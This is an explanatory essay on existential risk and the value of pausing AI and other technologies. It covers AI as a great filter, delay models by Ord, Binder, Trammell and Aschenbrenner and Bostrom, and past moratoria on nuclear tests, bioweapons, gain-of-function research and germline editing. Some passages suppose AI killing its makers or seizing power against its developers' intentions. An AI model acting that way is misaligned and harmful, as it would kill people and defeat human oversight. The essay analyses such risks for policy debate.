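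In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts include the forces that speed up the process but omit those that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs and influence may organize, strike, vote for bans or fight. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it doesn't imply a safe future, since he expects the prospect of powerful AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before such AI arrives.

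### AI and the silence of the universe

Astronomers have searched for signs of other civilizations for more than 60 years and found none. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) suggests that AI is the reason. Garrett argues that civilizations tend to build superintelligence before they can settle other planets, and that most then collapse within 100 to 200 years. The AI might kill its makers, or AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and the AI.

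Garrett uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. He assumes that the galaxy produces about 0.1 habitable planets a year and, optimistically, that a tenth of them develop a technical civilization. The number of civilizations is then 0.1 × 0.1 × L, where L is how many years each one lasts. If L is 100 to 200, there are only one or two, which is consistent with our not having detected any signals.

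But the silence could have other explanations. Many biologists think that far fewer planets produce civilizations. If only one in a million does, then even if civilizations last a million years, the average number in the galaxy at any time is 0.1 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000, or 0.1. The galaxy would therefore usually be silent even without AI.

A more serious objection is that we should be able to see an AI that outlived its makers. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 essay about "unfriendly AI", takes this point from the economist Robin Hanson. Ivliev calculates that probes moving at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that if a disaster struck a civilization after it had built self-copying probes, the probes would keep spreading, so such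 disasters cannot explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. Garrett himself accepts that machine civilizations would be well suited to space travel.

There are several replies:

- **The AI fails too.** *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that many hostile AIs have unstable or contradictory goals and break down. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects falling birth rates to end civilizations and thinks their machines, being mere tools, would then stop.
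- **It spreads too fast to see.** An AI expanding at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy only about a century behind its own light, so its victims would have little warning. But if such AIs were common, one would probably have reached Earth long ago.
- **It is hard to detect.** Ivliev expects AI to spread through small, quiet probes. Even so, he thinks the lack of any trace near the Sun suggests that no old civilization within reach got that far.

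The first and third replies have to hold for almost every civilization, because a single conspicuous exception would end the silence. The silence is therefore some evidence that AIs that expand across the galaxy are rare. It is poor evidence about the risk to humanity because, as the 2012 essay notes, intelligent life might almost never arise and still have a substantial chance of being destroyed by AI when it does.

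### Whether AI successors count as survival

The best argument for counting a future with AI and no humans as survival is that a future is valuable because of the lives in it. If machines can love, be curious and enjoy their existence, it is hard to see why they would need human DNA for their lives to matter. People already expect their descendants to replace them and to hold different values. Machines could also live in places that would kill a human, so a future limited to human bodies might be much smaller. Machines might also preserve human life. Ivliev imagines probes that carry genomes and embryos to other stars.

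The best case for calling humanity's replacement by AI a catastrophe starts with the people who would die. If AI killed eight billion people, nothing its successors achieved would make up for it to the victims. Comparing AI to humanity's children also works poorly if AI seized power against its developers' intentions, since parents raise their children and usually hope they will take over. The machines might also feel nothing. Dougan thinks they will never be conscious, in which case they might fill a galaxy without any of them enjoying it.

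Nobody knows how to determine whether a machine is conscious, so one way to compare the two views is by expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs are conscious, and a 20% chance that conscious AIs would create a future as good as the one humans would have made. If the future is otherwise worthless, its expected value is 10% of the human one, and losing the other 90% is an existential catastrophe by most standards. Someone who puts both chances at 95% would expect to keep about 90% of the value. But someone who cares mainly about people now alive would consider their deaths a catastrophe regardless of these probabilities.

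The case for AI successors is much stronger if people choose them freely and nobody dies as a result. It also gives no reason to rush, since people who keep control could still hand it to AI later, when they may know more about whether AI is conscious.

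## When delaying a technology lowers total risk and when it raises it

A moratorium gives people time to make a dangerous technology safer, but they remain exposed to every other danger while they wait. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly the technology becomes safer and how dangerous the world is in the meantime. It also depends on what one is trying to protect, because a delay that improves humanity's odds can still lead to the deaths of many people alive today.

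### Relinquishment and the urn of inventions

The best-known early call to give up whole fields of research came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", according to an article carried by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy. He cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because those weapons had no commercial value, whereas genetic engineering also produces medicines.

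In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that such developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic.

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He thought secrecy could keep them apart for perhaps five years. Clancy points out that five years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world's defenses.

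Even a halt that everyone obeyed could be a mistake, because it might also stop work on defenses. For example, the knowledge that helps people design a virus also helps them design a vaccine.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument gives a more general reason to worry about new technology. *Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress, explains that Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning broadly beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys humanity. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

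Only a few states have nuclear weapons, but McAleese notes that synthetic biology could eventually give anyone comparable destructive power. Preventing disaster might then require universal surveillance or much better global coordination. Universal surveillance would create a risk of permanent tyranny.

Suppose one new technology in a thousand is catastrophic. Developing a hundred technologies then carries a 9.5% chance of producing at least one catastrophic one, whether it takes ten years or a thousand. Slower development only postpones the danger unless people use the time to examine each technology before developing it, or to develop protective technologies first.

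### The condition for waiting

Let r be the transition risk from building a technology now, and let n be the yearly risk from everything else. Assume for the moment that if the transition goes well, the technology puts an end to those other risks. Building it now gives a survival chance of 1 − r. If people wait a year and r falls by d, the chance becomes (1 − n)(1 − r + d). Waiting is better, to a close approximation, when:

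d > n(1 − r)

The right-hand side is the chance that something else destroys a world that would have come through the transition safely.

Suppose the transition risk is Ord's 10% for unaligned AI, and each year of safety work cuts it by a hundredth of its value, or 0.1 percentage points. His estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics come to about 3.4% over a century, or 0.034% a year. During a one-year delay, these other risks lower the chance of survival by 0.034% × 0.90, or 0.031 points. The safety work gains more than that, so the delay raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 90.07%. For scale, 0.07% of the world's population is more than five million people.

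Delaying AI by a year breaks even if safety work lowers the AI risk by 0.031 percentage points a year, or about 0.3% of that risk. If safety work progresses more slowly, building AI immediately is better. The table shows how other assumptions change the result. All figures are in percentage points for a one-year delay.

| Assumption | Cost of waiting | Fall in AI risk | Change in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
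| Ord's figures, as above | 0.031 | 0.100 | +0.069 |
| Safe AI would end only half of the other risks | 0.015 | 0.100 | +0.085 |
| Safe AI would also protect against other new and unforeseen dangers | 0.079 | 0.100 | +0.021 |
| The halt makes a great-power war likelier by two points a year | 0.121 | 0.100 | −0.021 |
| Nobody uses the time for safety work | 0.031 | 0 | −0.031 |
| AI risk rises by a hundredth of its value | 0.031 | −0.100 | −0.131 |

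The third row adds Ord's estimates for other new technologies (1 in 50) and unforeseen dangers (1 in 30). The more a technology would have protected people, the more risk a delay adds. If safe AI did not reduce other risks, waiting would not lower the chance of survival, and any progress on safety would justify the delay.

For the fourth row, if a great-power war adds five percentage points to existential risk, the halt would have to raise the yearly chance of war by about 1.5 percentage points to cancel its benefit. That would be a very large increase over the historical rate of 2% a year, though a dispute over enforcement might conceivably produce it.

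AI risk could rise during a halt, as in the last row, if computer hardware kept improving. McAleese calls the resulting surplus of cheap computing power a hardware overhang. More organizations could afford to build superintelligence once the halt ended, including some without the money for a safety team, and they would probably race each other. Slowing hardware progress as well would avoid this, but chipmakers have strong reasons to resist.

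### How long to wait

A delay that helps this year may not help forever. The AI risk shrinks as safety work continues, so each further cut of 1% is worth less, while the yearly risk from everything else stays the same. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out when to stop. If AI risk falls by a fixed share k each year, waiting makes sense until it reaches:

r = n / (n + k)

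With the figures above, this is 0.034 / 1.034, or 3.3%. Reaching it would take about 110 years and raise the overall chance of survival to 93%. If AI risk fell by 10% of its value a year instead, the best delay would be 32 years, and survival would be nearly 99%. Faster safety work therefore shortens the best moratorium and makes it much more useful.

Binder's example uses a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10%, which gives a threshold of about 1%. But a government cares mainly about its own country. If it puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, it will deploy AI once the risk falls to 9%. Publishing a safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, a frightened government might deploy AI immediately, even though humanity would be better off waiting until the risk fell to about 1%.

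McAleese favors delay much more strongly. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He puts the total from all state risks at 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than that yearly reduction. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

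The estimates differ for two main reasons. In McAleese's estimate, AI risk falls ten times as fast as in the worked example, and he leaves engineered pandemics out of the yearly risk because he treats them as a transition risk. He also notes that Ord's 10% already allows for much future safety work, so the risk from building superintelligence today should be higher. A higher starting risk favors delay, because the same percentage cut removes more risk.

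McAleese becomes more cautious about delaying superintelligence once he includes other new technologies, whose combined risk he puts at about 8% this century. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might help humanity avoid those dangers. If it came later, humanity would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well.

The third row of the table allows for this by spreading the extra dangers over the century. On those figures, the best delay is about 21 years, which raises the chance of survival only to 90.2%. A delay of a hundred years would lower it to about 88%. One can therefore support a short halt and still strongly oppose a very long one. McAleese would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies too, so that delaying AI does not leave people exposed to them.

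### Halting everything

Halting only AI leaves people free to improve vaccines, clean energy and disease detection, while halting all new technology leaves existing arsenals in place with no prospect of better defenses. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill warns that long stagnation could trap humanity at a dangerous level of technology, even though he thinks this century's existential risk is fairly low.

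Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this concern in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it usually lowers X.

For example, suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a yearly risk of 0.2%. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 18%. If it takes 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. Moving faster brings the most dangerous technologies sooner, which may look alarming, but people also leave them behind sooner.

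Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard rate at its present level, and even a low rate makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might drop at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

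This does not explain why more advanced technology should ever be safe. In the second part of the model, it can become safe because people are willing to give up more for safety as they get richer. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrializes and then falls once its people can afford to clean up, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect existential risk to follow a similar path.

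In their model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of sacrificing it for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to:

A^α × x^β

The main example uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming the same amount, x halves, so the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², which halves it. People can therefore become safer without becoming poorer, though in practice they split the gains between safety and consumption.

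How people split their resources between consumption and safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, rich people soon have little use for more goods and spend heavily on safety, so the hazard rate falls fast enough to make survival possible. If γ is 1 or less, they spend too much on consumption, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates in economics.

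The simulation has 2% yearly growth and a hazard rate of 0.1% today, which starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology removes ten years of risk and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The simulated government discounts future welfare by 2% a year and still buys more safety as people get richer, so the result doesn't require a government that cares much about the distant future.

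### When faster growth is more dangerous

The result changes if the danger comes from inventing things. Suppose that doubling the speed of invention multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, while halving the time needed to make the same discoveries. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel, as with the urn. If ζ is 2, the hazard rate is four times as high for half as long, so the total risk doubles. Safety policy makes the result more favorable to speed, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that other plausible models could reverse it.

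In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero because some dangerous technology already exists. If all the danger came from new inventions, a complete halt would be safest. Their main result concerns speeding up every technology together, so it does not show whether to slow one of them, and they explicitly support regulating dangerous technologies. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business site, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the paper that caution should come "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking".

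In another example, acceleration is disastrous because safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows too fast for them to keep up, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. Supporters of an AI moratorium have something like this in mind, since treaties and trustworthy inspections take years to set up however fast the computers are.

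Carl Shulman raised a related objection to an earlier version of the model, in a comment quoted in the EA Forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model treats safety policy as a single global decision, but each country suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and may leave others to pay for preventing it. Rich countries could then keep spending too little on safety, and growth would reduce risk by less than the model predicts.

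Others doubt that stagnation is so dangerous. One reader, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, expected the hazard rate to fall close to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that if risk is low today but would peak very high later, stagnation might be better than going through that peak.

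Both sides can be right because they consider different lengths of time. Suppose continued progress carries Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 and then leads to lasting safety. The table shows how long a stagnant world would take to build up the same risk.

| Yearly risk in a stagnant world | Time to reach a total risk of 1 in 6 |
|---|---|
| 0.003% (McAleese's state risks) | About 6,100 years |
| 0.034% (nuclear war and engineered pandemics) | About 540 years |
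| 0.1% (Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation) | About 180 years |

On all three figures, complete stagnation gives better odds of surviving the next century but worse odds over a long enough future. Two people who agree on every probability should therefore disagree about stagnation if one cares about the next hundred years and the other about the next million. Stagnation would also keep billions of people poorer than they could be, a harm not included in these odds.

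*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, another EA Forum essay, argues that without advanced AI, technology would stagnate permanently. That seems too strong, since people made rapid progress for two centuries without it. The argument is a more reasonable objection to a permanent ban on AI than to a ten-year moratorium.

### What growth and science are worth

The calculations so far cover only survival. Clancy also counts the health and income that people would lose if science slowed down. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against the danger that faster progress in biology would bring engineered pandemics sooner, possibly before AI or anything else could protect people from them.

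Clancy finds that if extinction is impossible, science is worth accelerating as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people a year, or roughly 12 million. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts gave a 10% chance that, at some point before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Even if such a pathogen killed 10% of humanity, the expected toll would average only about 0.013% a year. Pandemics that don't threaten extinction are therefore not enough to justify slowing science as a whole.

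The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear, because it then depends on whose forecasts to believe and on an ethical judgment about the value of the future. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, faster science is a bad choice under the experts' figures if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more for the same to be true under the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans toward.

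The economist Charles Jones modeled a similar trade-off for AI in 2024, which Bostrom (2026) describes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the model, society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. If γ is 1, each year of growth adds 0.1 to a level of welfare that starts at 6. Continuing is worthwhile until welfare reaches 10, when a 1% risk of losing it offsets the 0.1 gain. That takes 40 years, after which people are 55 times as rich but the total risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after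 about four and a half years, when the total risk is only 4%.

Giving more weight to future people would hardly change these answers, because extinction would deprive them of everything, but they would also inherit the higher income if humanity survives. The answers depend on how valuable it is to make lives richer compared with there being any lives at all.

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk from AI is much higher if AI also saves lives. Extra income matters less as people get richer, but survival matters just as much, so the chance to save lives justifies more risk than higher income alone.

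### People who die during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues in his paper that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing aging. If so, people would die because of a delay even if no catastrophe happened during it.

He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

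Average life expectancy can be misleading here. At a 96% risk, it rises from 40 years to 56, but only because a 4% chance of living for centuries outweighs a 96% chance that everybody dies. The result also depends on a medical revolution. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom's model with waiting is close to the delay condition, except that n is now the chance that a person dies in a given year. The table uses the same 10% AI risk as before and assumes that successful AI would have prevented these deaths.

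| What the decision-maker wants to avoid | Yearly risk while waiting | Yearly fall in AI risk that justifies waiting, as a share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, on Ord's figures | 0.034% | 0.3% |
| A healthy 20-year-old's own death | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Deaths of people now alive, at today's death rate | 0.76% | 7% |
| Deaths of people now alive, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 22% |
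| An old person's own death | 5% | 45% |

Bostrom's rate of 2.5% is the constant yearly risk of death that would give people another 40 years to live on average. But the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.76% of the world's population, because most people alive now are not yet old. His model therefore overstates the deaths from short delays by a factor of about three. Even with the lower rate, AI risk would have to fall more than 20 times as fast to justify a delay as it would have to if only humanity's survival mattered.

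These calculations give no weight to people who do not yet exist. In an opening note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside which timing would minimize existential risk, and warns that his analysis omits other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

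Other ethical assumptions also change the best delay, sometimes by decades. Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year. In Bostrom's basic model, it is then best to launch superintelligence at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years, because the centuries they might gain count for much less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

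Giving priority to the worst off usually favors speed, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later launch. But someone who thinks 70 years is a full life, and that further years add little, should favor a longer delay, because the young would have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old would gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because most very old hospital patients in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

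For many cases he prefers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. Researchers could learn much more from testing the actual system than from studying weaker ones. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, about another year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown.

If work on the finished system could halve a 10% risk in a year, the first year of waiting would remove five percentage points of risk, and deaths during that year would offset only about 2.25 of them, even at Bostrom's high death rate. The best pause would last about a year and a half. If a halt comes too early, people might lose patience before work on the finished system can begin.

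The length of the pause should also depend on the test results. Bostrom simulates tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. They cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can reveal a very dangerous system. Developers who follow the results launch sooner when the system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing. This favors a moratorium that ends when a system meets a safety condition over one that ends on a fixed date, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

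## What past technology moratoria achieved

A delay can lower risk only if people stop working on the technology. Some supporters of a pause on AI cite past halts as proof that this is possible, while skeptics reply that nobody can stop a technology for long. History since the 1950s offers some support for each view. Biologists once postponed a class of experiments because they were asked to in a letter, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program just as it signed a treaty banning such weapons.

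### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. The bacterium they used most also lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer-causing genes or antibiotic resistance.

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others responded with a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had settled some of the open questions.

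Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Many scientists protested, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The library calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* mentions earlier self-restraint in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

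In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do next. Most agreed that the work could resume under strict rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The required precautions ranged from ordinary good practice for the safest experiments to airlocks and protective clothing for the riskiest. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Politicians proposed several laws, but none passed. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

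Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The halt therefore probably prevented no disaster, but it had few drawbacks and reassured the public. It was also easier because hardly anyone was making money from the technique at the time. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the halt had ended.

### The nuclear test moratorium

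Nuclear tests had obvious military value. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1953 to 1958. Fallout from these tests alarmed people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried through last tests that autumn, and the moratorium began in November.

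That summer, experts from both sides had met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But small underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

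The two sides argued for years over the number of inspections. The usual American figure was 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors. The Soviet Union usually offered three. Suppose it had carried out five secret tests in a year, and inspectors had chosen sites at random:

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one secret test |
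|---|---|
| 20 (usual American figure) | 68% |
| 8 (later American figure) | 35% |
| 5 (lowest that President Kennedy would consider) | 23% |
| 3 (usual Soviet offer) | 14% |

Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so these figures are too low. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought even an imperfect system would deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. The negotiators came close to a deal in spring 1960, but relations soured after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

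The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. Monitors had not caught anyone cheating. Military leaders in the United States and the Soviet Union had been pressing for new tests, and Khrushchev gave in first. The Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

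The moratorium seems to have postponed nuclear tests rather than prevented them. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Averaged over the 50 months from the start of the moratorium to the end of 1962, that is at least 48 a year, compared with about 38 a year from 1953 to 1958. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure includes British tests and leaves out underground ones.

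### The partial treaty and today's moratorium

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped trying to ban every nuclear test. In July 1963 they needed only 12 days to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed underground tests, so it did not need inspectors.

This treaty lasted, and it largely ended the fallout. A US government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, with China doing so until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, since it made underground testing routine.

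In 1996 governments agreed on a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatures but is not in force, because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Even so, nearly every nuclear-armed state has stopped testing. The United States last carried out a nuclear explosion in 1992, and North Korea, the only country to test openly this century, last did so in 2017.

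This informal moratorium is now under strain. The United States accuses China of a small secret test in June 2020, which China denies. The treaty's monitors found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but they can detect only explosions of about 500 metric tons of TNT or more (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). That threshold is a tenth of what it was for underground tests in 1958, but still too high to settle the dispute. Inspectors cannot visit the site because the treaty is not in force.

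President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing in October 2025. The following March, a senior official told the Senate that the government had not decided what tests to carry out, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). In September 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Better detection could help save the moratorium, because countries may abandon a halt over suspected violations that nobody can check, even if everyone has complied.

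### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the convention has no formal verification system.

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The program became the largest ever and continued into at least the 1990s. An organization called Biopreparat ran a network of secret laboratories and factories. The University of Kent's *Biopreparat* explains that outsiders learned the extent of the violation only in the 1990s, after some of the program's scientists had defected.

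The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention stayed largely hidden for about two decades, whereas other countries detected the Soviet return to atmospheric nuclear testing at once. Many of the same buildings, skills and equipment can be used to make either vaccines or weapons, so the difference may lie mainly in what people intend. The treaty may even have made cheating more attractive, because the United States had given up its own biological weapons. The treaty still made such weapons illegitimate, which may have discouraged other governments from building them, but without inspections nobody can say how many.

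### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Some of this work makes viruses more harmful or easier to spread, to learn which ones might cause a pandemic. Critics fear accidents and misuse. After two controversial studies of bird flu, bird flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year, starting in 2012.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had written a new policy, which it expected to take 12 months (U.S. government, 2014). The policy took 38 months. NIH's director said the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

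The policy that ended the pause in December 2017 required a special review before the government funded the riskiest work. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects reviewed in the years that followed. Reviewers approved two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two.

One condition for approval was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected, in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that researchers could always meet this condition by asking a question so narrow that only the dangerous experiment could answer it. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the reviews working before the pause ended.

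A second halt began on May 5, 2025, one day before a newer oversight policy was due to take effect. The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had written another policy, which was due within 120 days. Its definition covered work on any disease-causing agent and listed seven kinds of outcome, such as making a disease more harmful or resistant to treatment. NIH told researchers to check their own projects and suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis.

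The U.S. government took 441 days to issue its new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for dangerous research and sends borderline projects to an independent board. The board may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered, so a false statement has at most about a one-in-four chance of being randomly audited. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Officials must review the policy every four years, but it sets no condition for ending the ban.

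The policy also does not ban privately funded research. A footnote says that such a ban would require a new law. Controlling funding can stop research quickly, but only when researchers depend on that funding. Within days of the policy's release, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research is ambiguous, and that the ban will stop work the country needs to prepare for outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

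### Editing future generations

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, and the resulting children can pass the changes on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A second pregnancy produced a third edited child. China imprisoned the scientist for three years and changed its law. Foong (2025) reports in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that he has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

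The scandal led several prominent scientists to call in 2019 for a global moratorium, under which countries would promise not to allow such pregnancies unless certain conditions were met. NIH's director supported the idea, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes scientists as divided, and no worldwide agreement followed.

In May 2025, three organizations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year halt to heritable human genome editing. ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of evidence that such editing is safe, the small number of patients who would need it, and the lack of ethical agreement. The statement has no legal force, though the United States, much of Europe and many other countries already prohibit the practice. The organizations repeated their call in November, after news reports of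 companies trying to make the practice acceptable.

In June 2026, ISCT drew attention to a report that a newer, more precise editing method had corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) calls for the halt to last at least ten years and until the world has strong ethical and legal rules. A date alone would be easier to apply, but editing may not be safe by 2035.

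The 2018 experiment became known because He Jiankui disclosed it, not because monitoring caught it. An edited child looks like any other, so a clinic that kept quiet could easily escape notice. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that everyone else has complied.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life normally uses only one of them. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned that such an organism could threaten humanity's survival, because immune systems might fail to recognize it and it might spread unchecked. They asked for a halt before anyone had built one. Kate Adamala, a biologist who had taken early steps toward a mirror cell, came to share these concerns after talking to biosecurity experts.

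One immunologist disputed the warning, telling AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that it took too little account of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might help.

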